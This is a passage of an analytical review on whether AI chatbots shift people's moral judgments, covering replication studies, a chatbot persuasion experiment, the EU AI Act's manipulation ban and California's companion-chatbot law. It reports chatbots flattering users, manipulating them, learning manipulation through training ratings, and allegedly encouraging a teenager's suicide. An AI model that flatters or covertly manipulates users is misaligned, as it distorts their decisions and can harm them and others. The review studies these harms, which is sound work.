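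The smaller published experiments also tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if small studies with weak results had stayed unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin estimated the missing results and added them to the published ones, the average effect fell to −0.01. This correction depends on guesses about studies nobody has seen, but the unpublished experiments they did find also suggest a smaller effect. The vast majority of experiments in both groups had checked that their methods induced disgust, so a failure to induce it does not explain the unpublished results.

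Experiments that used tastes and smells found the largest effects on moral judgment. In one of the best known, 57 people tasted a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those who had the bitter one judged wrongdoing more harshly. In 2020, a team reported that 11 laboratories had repeated the experiment with 1,137 people and found no reliable effect.

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have just done something good, or been reminded of their virtues, feel freer to behave badly. If the effect is real, it is an obvious way for a flattering chatbot to do harm. Hofmann and colleagues saw a similar pattern in daily life but could not show what caused it. In a 2009 experiment by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, students who wrote about themselves using words such as "caring" and "generous" then gave less to charity. Irene Blanken and colleagues failed to replicate this line of work in three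 attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 people. The wider evidence is less clear. Across 91 studies of licensing, the average effect size was 0.31, but a later analysis that corrected for selective publication put it between −0.05 and 0.18, depending on the method.

The Ten Commandments study measured behavior and offered real money. Students searched for pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and a few chosen at random would earn $10 for each puzzle they said they had solved. Some could take their worksheets with them, so nobody could check their claims. In this group, students who had just tried to list ten books from high school claimed an average of 4.22 puzzles, and those who had tried to list the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. Students who could not cheat solved about three, so the reminder of the commandments seemed to have eliminated cheating.

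Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, following a plan the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after the Commandments than after the books, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. The original study found a reduction of 1.45, which is far outside that range. Leib and colleagues likewise found that written advice to be honest didn't make people more honest in the die-roll game.

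The finding about signatures fared worst. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people cheat less if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence came from laboratory experiments and more than 13,000 car insurance policies. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, though a lower figure could have saved them money. In 2020, the same researchers and two new colleagues reported that they could not replicate the effect in the direct replication in the table or in five related experiments with 4,559 people.

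A year later, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In the data, about as many customers had driven 45,000 miles as 15,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Real drivers cluster around a typical distance, with fewer at the extremes. The journal retracted the paper, and in 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the laboratory experiment with 101 people.

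These last two cases weaken any claim that real stakes make a result trustworthy. One had real money at stake. The other, the insurance study, seemed to include a large field experiment on customers' ordinary behaviour, and so to have everything that critics of vignettes ask for.

### Findings that held up

Many vignette studies have replicated well. Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to test claims that other philosophers base on their own intuitions. In one project, 20 teams in eight countries repeated 40 of these studies, published between 2003 and 2015. Depending on how they defined success, between 70% and 78% replicated, compared with 36% to 47% in a similar project in psychology. The effects were also only slightly smaller than in the original studies. The average correlation between what the researchers changed and how people answered fell from 0.39 to 0.34.

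In one study that replicated, people read about a company chairman who approves a plan purely for profit. Some read that the plan will also harm the environment, and others that it will help it. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care about the effect on the environment. People usually say he harmed the environment intentionally, but not that he helped it intentionally.

The project also offers some direct support for online research. Of 24 findings that researchers first obtained from students or passers-by, 20 replicated in online samples. The original studies had a median of only 85 participants, so findings from small samples can replicate if the effect is large. A correlation of 0.39 corresponds to a d of about 0.85, which 85 people are usually enough to detect.

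A replication can succeed even if the effect is much smaller than in the original study. In a 2007 experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, people imagined a universe in which earlier events completely determine everything that happens. In an unemotional example, 23% held the person responsible, compared with 64% when the example was a shocking crime. The replication project counted its own replication as a success, but an analysis of several other replications found that the emotional content explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers.

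In a much larger study of trolley problems, *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested whether two findings from an American study held among 27,502 people in 45 countries. The first was that people find it less acceptable to sacrifice someone by physical force, such as pushing him off a bridge, than by other means, such as operating a switch. This held in all three groups of countries, Eastern, Southern and Western, and also when the researchers replaced the trolley with a speedboat. Effect sizes ranged from 0.27 to 0.59.

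The second finding was that physical force makes a bigger difference to people's judgments when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. The evidence for this was strong in Western countries and inconclusive in Eastern ones. In Southern countries, it depended on the dilemma and on which participants the researchers included. These results don't show a cultural difference, because Bago and colleagues wanted 1,800 usable participants in each group of countries but had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South for the trolley dilemmas.

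They had too few usable participants because their rules excluded 80.6% of the people who took part, often for already knowing about such dilemmas. The effect of physical force appeared with or without these exclusions. Researchers who exclude many participants, as Krügel and colleagues did, could also check whether their results hold without the exclusions.

### Which group AI advice resembles

To look for a pattern, the philosophy project's team sorted studies by what differed between the groups. Some studies changed the scenario or task itself, such as whether the chairman's plan does harm or good. Others kept the scenario but changed its surroundings or presentation, for example by making people do a second task while they read it. A third set compared different kinds of people. The team then sorted 99 studies from the psychology project in the same way.

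| What differed between the groups | Replicated in experimental philosophy | Replicated in psychology |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario or task | 28 of 31 | 64.5% |
| Its surroundings or presentation | 1 of 4 | 20.5% |
| The kind of people | 1 of 4 | 31.3% |

The philosophy project repeated very few studies of the second and third kinds, but the psychology project shows the same pattern with larger numbers. The pattern also fits the findings about morality. Soap, bitter drinks and lists of commandments are supposed to influence people without their noticing, and they don't change the moral question. Whether the chairman's plan does harm is part of the question, so its effect on the answer is unsurprising.

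AI advice has features of both groups. Mira's quarrel is the same whether the chatbot affirms or criticises her, so by the project's definitions the advice is part of the surroundings, like the soap. But participants read the advice, know that it concerns the question they are answering and can accept or reject it. In those respects it is much closer to a change in the scenario. Opposite advice should therefore keep producing different judgments when other teams repeat these experiments. Krügel and colleagues' follow-up, Wolff's four studies, and Cheng and colleagues' vignettes and live chats already suggest this.

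Many of the more specific claims about AI advice look more like the findings that failed to replicate. These include claims that it matters whether the adviser has a human name, sounds warm or is labelled "AI", and that certain kinds of people are especially easy to influence. Some have already proved unstable, since a human name and a favourable attitude to AI each seemed to matter in a vignette study but not in live conversation. It would be unwise to rely on such claims after a single study.

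A finding that replicates may still not mean what its discoverers think. If participants agree with a chatbot only to please the researchers, participants in every replication will do the same. Any other flaw built into the design will also recur, as the next experiment illustrates.

### A shift that seemed to grow

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, reports some of the largest and longest-lasting effects of AI on moral judgment. In the laboratory, 53 people rated eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher uses a ruler to hit the hand of a pupil who fell asleep. After rating each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. The chatbot tried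 to change the rating for four of the scenes by discussing them, and for the other four it chatted about neutral subjects, such as a preference for cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes once more.

The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for one or the other at random if it was exactly 5. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which happened to only about half the participants, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the control scenes, taken together, barely changed.

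The problem is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way by themselves. Someone who rates the teacher 8 may firmly believe it, or may have misread the scene or be in a bad mood. The bad mood probably won't be there next time. A set of ratings that researchers pick out for being high will therefore be lower on average when the same people rate again, even if nobody has talked to them. This is regression to the mean, and a simple formula predicts its size:

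expected second rating = mean + r(first rating − mean)

Here r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings. If everyone were perfectly consistent, r would be 1 and the ratings wouldn't move. The control scenes had an average first rating of 5.58, which can serve as the mean. For the scenes that started at 7.48, two assumed values of r give:

- r = 0.9: 5.58 + 0.9 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 7.29
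- r = 0.7: 5.58 + 0.7 × (7.48 − 5.58) = 6.91

People can probably remember a rating they gave five minutes ago, so the higher value of r seems reasonable for the immediate result. Regression would then account for 0.19 of the 0.50-point fall, leaving 0.31 for the chatbot. After two weeks people have forgotten their first answer, so r should be lower. At 0.7, regression would account for 0.57 of the 0.67-point fall and leave 0.10 for the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect would have shrunk by two-thirds even though the ratings kept falling.

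These figures are illustrations, since the true values of r could be higher or lower. The formula also assumes that everyone's ratings drift towards the same average, though someone who is strict about everything will drift towards a higher one. Regression explains less of the shift towards strictness. The participants concerned rated the control scenes 5.40 on average, so an r of 0.7 predicts a rise from 3.19 to 3.86, well below the 4.67 they gave after two weeks, though this result is based on only 26 people.

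Teng and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing the scenes the chatbot had discussed with control scenes whose ratings had started on the same side of 5. Straight after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly further for the discussed scenes, both towards leniency (p = 0.045) and towards strictness (p = 0.008). Ratings of the control scenes that started high had not detectably changed in those five minutes. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency only just reached significance.

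Teng and colleagues' check of the two-week result is less convincing. Between the second and third ratings, scores for the high-rated control scenes fell significantly (p = 0.005), while scores for the scenes the chatbot had argued about stayed roughly the same. They conclude that the persuasion lasted and that regression affected only the controls. But if the controls fell towards the discussed scenes, the gap that measures the chatbot's effect narrowed. The difference between the two patterns was also significant (p = 0.033), which suggests that the effect on leniency faded. Comparing the change from the first rating to the third in both sets of scenes would show how much of the effect remained, but they don't report that comparison.

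The claim that the effect grew is weak even without regression, because the further change over the two weeks for the discussed scenes could easily have been due to chance.

The study's main measure has a related flaw. It expresses each change as a share of the first rating. For scenes the chatbot discussed, a change counts as positive if it went the way the chatbot was arguing, whether that was up or down. For control scenes, every rise counts as positive and every fall as negative. Suppose that one rating drifts from 7 to 6 and another from 3 to 4, for no reason except regression. The average score is:

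- if the chatbot discussed these scenes: (1/7 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.24
- if they were control scenes: (−1/7 + 1/3) / 2 ≈ 0.10

The same drift looks more than twice as large in the first case. The actual averages after two weeks were 0.16 for the discussed scenes and 0.03 for the controls, so some of that difference may come from the scoring. The researchers could have avoided this by scoring each control scene according to what the chatbot would have argued.

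The controls also do not show what an ordinary discussion of the same scene would have done. Someone who spends five minutes talking about why a teacher might hit a pupil will probably think of arguments on both sides, and may then choose a less extreme rating whatever the chatbot argues. A control conversation about cats and dogs gives that person no new reason to reconsider. A chatbot that discussed the scene without taking a side would have been a better control.

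The reported effect sizes also need careful interpretation. Teng and colleagues report an immediate d of 0.83 for leniency. The scenes in this group were selected for initial ratings above 5, so participants' average ratings varied much less than for the control scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.69 compared with 1.23. Dividing the 0.50-point fall by 0.69 gives 0.73, while dividing it by 1.23 gives 0.41. The same fall can therefore look large or fairly small, depending on which standard deviation is used.

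The choice of scenes may also have made ratings easier to shift. The researchers picked scenes that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, with moderate confidence, so that opinions could move in either direction. People may be much harder to move on questions they feel sure about. Participants' views of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved moved only slightly in the chatbot's direction immediately after the conversations, and two weeks later the main measure showed no detectable difference from the controls.

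Finally, Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because they found the persuasive chatbot and the neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. But people can easily recognise a sales pitch without finding it more convincing than small talk. With 53 participants, the lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the ratings were equal. Participants rated the same scene immediately before and after a conversation about it, four times in an hour, so some may well have worked out what the researchers were looking for, and the researchers could have asked them whether they had.

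## What kind of evidence policymakers act on

A finding can replicate and still not be the kind of evidence a law requires. Psychologists usually test whether a chatbot's advice changes participants' average answer. A regulator who wants to fine the chatbot's maker has to show that the chatbot did something the law forbids, and often that someone was hurt or probably would be.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

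Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a law against AI that corrupts people's decisions. Someone must have sold, supplied or used the AI system, and three further conditions must all hold:

- the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique
- the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have
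- the decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to

According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the law firm Abreu Advogados' summary of later amendments, reports that two more prohibitions were added to Article 5 on 2 December 2026.

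The Act doesn't define manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which don't bind courts, describe it as influence that undermines people's autonomy, usually by covert means. Lawful persuasion is open about its aims and gives people accurate and relevant information. Influence can count as manipulation even if nobody intended it. A system might learn to manipulate because doing so earned it good ratings in training, which is also a common explanation for sycophancy. But the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the company had taken suitable precautions.

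It isn't clear how to classify flattery. A chatbot that tells Mira she had every right to cancel on her friend hides nothing from her, but it may leave out relevant information, namely the friend's side of the story.

Vignette studies can test whether people notice that advice has influenced them, as the first bridge experiment did. However, its participants had all read the advice, whereas the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly for people to consciously perceive. Vignettes also cannot show what a commercial chatbot does to its users, because researchers chose the reply. An authority would have to test the chatbot itself or obtain the company's logs and design documents.

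Whether influence is covert or open also doesn't predict how large its effect is. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one open conversation changed opinions far more than eight weeks of hidden arguments. The hidden arguments look more like manipulation, but a regulator would struggle to show that they materially distorted anyone's behaviour.

Experiments are more useful for proving distortion. The ban's test is whether people made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and random assignment is the best way to find out, at least for a group. The Commission counts effects on opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment, but a decision still has to follow. Rating an imaginary quarrel doesn't count as a decision, but making a false report in Leib and colleagues' die-roll game does, even though it cost the researchers only a few pence.

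No particular effect size counts as material. The Commission borrows a test from consumer law, under which a practice can be unfair if it is likely to change the average consumer's decision, and courts don't require proof that it changed a given percentage of decisions. This test suits experiments, which mostly report averages. But the Commission also lets authorities consider specific individuals when the manipulation is personalised, and an average across several hundred strangers is much less informative about them. The consumer law may also change under a proposal published on 11 November 2026, which would repeal the current directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation, with nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

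Significant harm is the hardest condition to prove by experiment. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is. A change in someone's moral standards isn't on the list, so an authority would have to show what harm the change led to. Harm to other people also counts, and that could include harm to Mira's friend, but researchers have almost never questioned people in the friend's position.

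For ethical reasons, even a long randomised trial will seldom provide evidence of serious harm. That evidence is more likely to come from complaints, medical records and court cases.

| What an authority must show | Vignette | Live chat | Field trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | Whether readers notice the influence | How the chatbot behaves in a study | How it behaves in ordinary use |
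| Material distortion | A change in judgment | A change in judgment or intention, or in a decision if the study includes a real one | A change in decisions people make in their own lives |
| Significant harm | No | Rarely | Mostly mild harm, for ethical reasons |

An authority can combine these sources. The effects need not have happened yet if "existing scientific knowledge and methods" and what is known about the system's real-life impact give enough reason to expect them. A vignette study could therefore support one step in the argument and a set of complaints another. But the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. No study in this field comes close to establishing all three conditions for moral advice.

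Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably impaired, and the Commission recommends precaution where the potential harm is significant but uncertain. The law therefore requires less evidence for children, which helps because less is available. Prolific, for example, doesn't admit anyone under 18.

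### What persuaded California

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243* on 13 October 2025. The law regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), operators must make certain disclosures, follow safety protocols and add safeguards for users they know to be minors. New York had passed similar rules earlier that year.

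The bill's sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla, relied heavily on individual cases. A press release from his office describes two teenagers who died, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, testified at several hearings. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature after learning of allegations that ChatGPT had encouraged Adam to end his life.

The legislature didn't need to know chatbots' average effect to require a protocol for users who talk about suicide. One well-documented failure can show that a safeguard is missing, even if it can't show how many lives the safeguard would save. Without a comparison group, the two deaths can't show how many young people chatbots harm, or what would have happened to these two without a chatbot. They would be much weaker grounds for banning companion chatbots altogether, since justifying a ban would require knowing how many people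 the chatbots help.

In July 2025 the bill still required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement. Paediatricians and the advocacy group Common Sense Media supported it, and an industry coalition opposed it. According to the final legislative analysis by the California Legislature (2025), the Assembly significantly narrowed the bill and removed the audits before passing it by 59 votes to 1. Without the audits, the law that resulted from two tragic cases will produce less of the systematic evidence that the debate had lacked.

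Neither case was about moral advice, and a legislator would find it much harder to build a hearing around Mira. Nobody can testify with nearly the same certainty or urgency that a chatbot ended a friendship. If chatbots do make people slightly less willing to apologise, the harm would be small in each of millions of quarrels and detectable only through statistics.

### The precedent of social media

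Governments have already faced this problem with social media and teenagers' mental health. In a May 2023 advisory, the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children and adolescents, and that there were ample signs of a serious risk. That December, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research didn't support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

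Murthy and the committee were reading largely the same literature. Murthy asked whether anyone had shown social media to be safe, and the committee asked whether anyone had shown it to cause harm across the population. Their conclusions are compatible because the answer to both questions can be no. Much of the apparent disagreement was about whether safety or harm had to be proved.

Scientists also disagreed about the evidence. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in a review for *Nature* that most of the data were correlational. She wrote that researchers who had looked for large effects had found small, mixed or no associations, and that teenagers who were already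 struggling might use social media more or differently.

Haidt answered that experiments also pointed to harm, but could miss much of it because they changed one person's habits at a time. A girl who gives up social media while all her friends stay on it may feel left out, even if the whole group would be happier without it. Research on chatbots has the same problem. A trial that gives Mira a flattering chatbot won't show what happens when her friend has one too and each chatbot tells its user that the other person should apologise.

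Haidt also argued that governments risked less by restricting children's access than by waiting. If the alarm proved false, they could reverse the restrictions with little harm done, whereas waiting could harm a generation. Critics can reply that restrictions also cut some teenagers off from friends and support, and draw attention away from other causes of distress.

Governments acted on social media before scientists agreed. In 2024 Murthy called for warning labels on social media, and Australia passed a law requiring platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts, which took effect in December 2025. The European Union has a proposed EU KIDS Act. The dispute has also reached AI law. The European Commission warns in its guidelines that addictive AI services could cause anxiety and depression in young people, and it cites a meta-analysis of the *association* between social media use and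 depressive symptoms. If officials treat AI the same way, they may well accept correlations and single-session experiments as grounds for protecting children, and may act before any year-long trial has finished.

### Why some scientists urge caution

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many psychologists offered governments advice based on existing research. In *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy*, IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) warned that much of that research wasn't ready to guide policy. Its samples were mostly Western, its estimates were imprecise, and its questionnaires had rarely been checked against behaviour. They proposed nine "evidence readiness levels", adapted from the scale NASA uses to judge whether a technology is ready for a mission.

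| Level | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Define the problem with the people most likely to use the results |
| 2 | Ask people in the intended setting how conditions there might alter the effect |
| 3 | Review existing studies systematically and look for signs of bias |
| 4 | Check that the materials and measures are valid in that setting |
| 5 | Consider possible benefits and harms with local experts |
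| 6 | Estimate the effect in a pilot sample |
| 7 | Test how it varies between people and settings when the stakes are low |
| 8 | Do the same when the stakes are higher |
| 9 | Apply the findings in the real setting and keep evaluating them |

IJzerman and colleagues consider advice based on evidence at level 3 or below an educated guess. They would express confidence only around level 7, after researchers had tested and replicated a finding in representative conditions.

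Research on AI's moral influence hasn't followed these levels in order. The live chats and the three-week trial of sycophantic AI provide the kind of estimates expected at level 6. But Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether their willingness-to-repair scale predicts real apologies, a level 4 question. IJzerman and colleagues warn that a level 6 study is of little use if the work it builds on is unreliable.

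Two replies accused them of using the wrong comparison. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, by the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments, points out that policymakers in a crisis can't wait until they are confident, as NASA can before a launch. Their decisions also depend on values, attitudes to risk and public acceptance, which no scale of evidence can settle.

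Białek, Kowal and colleagues, in *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, add that a government without good evidence will act on intuition instead. Once a vaccine exists, for example, officials must decide whether to make it compulsory, voluntary or the default, and they can't wait for someone to find the best method. They also argue that weak evidence rarely points in the wrong direction. In a set of 194 psychological replications, significant results in the original direction outnumbered significant reversals by 25 to 1. An intervention based on a false finding will therefore usually have no effect rather than backfire, though it can still waste money or take the place of a better one.

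The argument continued after the emergency. A 2023 article in *Nature* reviewed the 19 recommendations that had started it. *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT if you ignore those that were not* (Collins, 2023) gave a sceptical account of that review.

For moral advice, the replies apply better to companies than to governments. A legislature can wait another year to regulate chatbots, but a company has to decide now whether its chatbot will affirm Mira, challenge her, stay neutral or refuse to answer. Even weak evidence about those options may be better than none.

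### What happened when governments tried nudges

A nudge is a change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder letter, that leaves all their options open. Governments were quick to adopt nudges from academic research, which gives us a rare chance to compare the effects reported in studies with those achieved in practice. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares trials published in academic journals with a set of 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States.

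| Trials | Average increase in take-up | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

The average effect reported in journals was about six times as large as the one the government trials found. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of this 7.3-point gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. The government nudges still worked, and an extra 1.4 points can be worth having when a letter costs almost nothing and goes to a million people.

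Not every result on AI advice should be divided by six, because some of the main experiments are large and preregistered, which leaves less room for selective publication to inflate them. But experiments on sycophantic AI test the problem that a policy would try to solve, whereas nudge trials test the policy itself. A rule against flattery could achieve much less than the experiments suggest if people moved to a chatbot that ignored the rule, and the preference for flattery among Ibrahim and colleagues' participants suggests some would.

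### How much proof to demand

Many researchers want strong evidence before governments adopt restrictive AI laws. In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argue that the case for "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They also want more research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what exists without it. On this view, the bridge experiments are weak grounds for a law aimed only at AI, because the human adviser had at least as much influence as ChatGPT.

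Supporters of this approach think governments should act in the meantime. They have proposed testing by developers before models are released, monitoring for harm afterwards, and legal protection for independent researchers who study commercial systems.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry that a high standard of proof will delay action on risks that are real but hard to study. Companies hold much of the relevant information and pay for much of the research. Some effects are also easier to measure than others, and here shifts in judgment are far easier to measure than shifts in values. A government that acted only on published findings would know far more about how AI changes people's answers to trolley problems than about how it changes their friendships.

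Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which tried to delay regulation by calling for more research. Other historical cases don't support their argument, however. In the 1950s, American politicians held hearings on whether comic books turned children into delinquents, and few people now regret that Congress didn't ban them.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them keep records and report incidents. Scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments and regular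 reports on how people use a system after release.

This removes much of the disagreement, since both camps want more testing and monitoring. They still differ over how much to trust companies in the meantime, and over whether reporting duties are as cheap as Casper and colleagues believe. A report's usefulness also depends on what it covers. A company could file accurate incident reports for years without recording how often its chatbot took the user's side in a quarrel.

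### Cost and reversibility

The amount of proof a government needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose it can act now or wait a year for a trial that will settle whether a harm is real. Let p be the probability that the harm is real and that the measure would prevent it. If so, the measure prevents harm worth H each year, at a yearly cost of C. If not, it stays in force for n years before anyone repeals it. Acting now is better than waiting if:

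p(H − C) > (1 − p)nC

The left side is the expected benefit of starting a year early, and the right side is the expected cost of a mistake. With invented figures, the lowest probability that would justify acting now is:

| Measure | Yearly cost | Harm prevented each year | If repealed after 1 year | If repealed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning label | £1 million | £20 million | 5% | 34% |
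| A ban | £60 million | £100 million | 60% | 94% |

The same evidence could therefore justify a label but fall far short of justifying a ban. How easily a policy can be reversed matters almost as much as how burdensome it is, and Haidt's argument about social media depends on reversibility. A law with an expiry date needs less proof than one that will remain in force because nobody repeals it.

Harm can be irreversible too. If waiting a year could cost lives, H is very large and the threshold drops, which helps explain why California needed so little evidence to require a suicide protocol. By contrast, most quarrels can be mended a year later. Cheng and colleagues' call to hold developers accountable for sycophancy could mean anything from publishing test results to paying damages, which would require very different amounts of evidence.

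A policy also has to work, however cheap it is. In September 2023, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel presented evidence from the bridge experiments and some of their earlier work to European Commission officials at a seminar on behavioural science (*AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, 2023). In three of the earlier experiments, about 1,600 people faced a choice between friendship and duty. An algorithm's advice influenced them even when they knew that it was based on the views of convicted criminals. The team told the seminar that transparency was necessary but not sufficient for the responsible use of AI.

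The slides are on the Commission's website, which shows that officials took an interest in the research but not that it changed any policy. The AI Act still relies partly on disclosure, requiring companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. That should help someone who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. Mira has known all along that she was talking to a machine, so she would learn nothing new from a label.

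## How a study could settle the question

Much of the dispute about vignettes is over whether a quick measurement can stand in for a slow one. Researchers can collect Mira's answers about an invented quarrel in a minute, but they might wait weeks to learn whether she rings her friend. Medical researchers have the same problem when they can't wait years to see how long patients live, so they check whether a drug shrinks a tumour and call that measurement a surrogate. By the strictest standard, they should trust a surrogate only if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters.

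Ignoring that standard can kill people. Heart attack survivors whose hearts often beat irregularly are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients randomly received one of these drugs or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the same kind of drug to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that normally goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcomes worse. A chatbot that lectured Mira could have a similar effect if she learned to give contrite answers but became too resentful to ring.

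In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once researchers know someone's result on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the person had should tell them nothing more about the outcome. For Mira, that means:

P(she rings | her answer, her chatbot) = P(she rings | her answer)

If vignettes meet the criterion, then among people who rate their willingness to apologise at 5, those with a flattering chatbot will ring their friends as often as those with a neutral one. If the flattered group rings less often, the chatbot affects conduct in a way the rating doesn't capture. Few measures could pass this test perfectly, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a paper on using eye scans to study brain disease, calls the standard probably unrealistic.

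### Why a correlation is not enough

Some breast cancer patients have drug treatment before surgery, and sometimes no cancer remains afterwards. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 such patients. Those with no cancer left had less than half the others' risk of a later relapse or death. But a treatment that cleared the cancer in more patients did not reliably prevent more relapses and deaths. Across the trials, differences in how well treatments cleared the cancer explained only 3% of the differences in how well they prevented relapse and death. Surrogates can predict treatment effects much better. In another type of breast cancer treatment, differences in the effect on relapse-free survival explained 85% of the differences in the effect on survival.

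Most of the evidence that moral answers predict conduct, including the electric-shock experiments, compares individuals, so it shows at best that people who give kinder answers behave more kindly. To justify using vignettes to compare chatbots, researchers need to know whether a chatbot that changes people's answers also changes their conduct. Hüholt and Szech's mosquito-net experiment compared a hypothetical effect with a real one, but it made only one such comparison.

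Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate can predict outcomes for individuals but not the effects of treatments, and all three could apply to Mira. First, a treatment may affect the outcome directly. A flattering chatbot might leave her vignette answers unchanged but make her feel that she has talked about the quarrel enough. Second, something else may affect both measurements. Considerate people, for example, both say they would apologise and do so. Third, other people may react to the surrogate. Doctors give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours haven't responded, and Mira's sister might intervene if she hears that Mira doesn't plan to apologise.

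A good surrogate can also go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease worsened once explained 98% of the differences in their effects on survival. In a later analysis, after more follow-up treatments had become available, the figure was 46%. Researchers who validated a vignette with this year's chatbots would need to check it again with later ones.

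The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the disappearance of breast cancer before surgery as grounds for early approval of a drug, but requires evidence of lasting benefit before full approval. A regulator could similarly use vignette results to justify a provisional rule that lapses unless better evidence arrives.

### Combining several quick measurements

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several short-term measurements into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Suppose that a separate group of people have answered vignettes and kept records of their quarrels. Each extra point of willingness to apologise goes with 4 percentage points more attempts at repair, and each extra point of feeling in the right goes with 2 points fewer. An experiment then finds that a flattering chatbot lowers willingness by 0.5 points and raises the feeling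 of being in the right by 1 point. The predicted effect on attempts at repair is:

(−0.5 × 4) + (1 × −2) = −4 percentage points

This prediction relies on three assumptions. First, the experiment's groups must have been alike at the start, which random assignment ensures on average. Second, the vignettes together must capture every way the chatbot affects conduct, which is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set. Third, answers must relate to conduct in the same way in the experiment as in the separate group.

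Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s. The programme raised the employment rate in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The effect faded, so data from the first 18 months alone would have given an estimate of 11.7 points. The researchers used records from three other places to build an index that predicted later employment from early employment, earnings and welfare payments. The index estimated the nine-year average effect at 6.1 points from Riverside's first 18 months of data.

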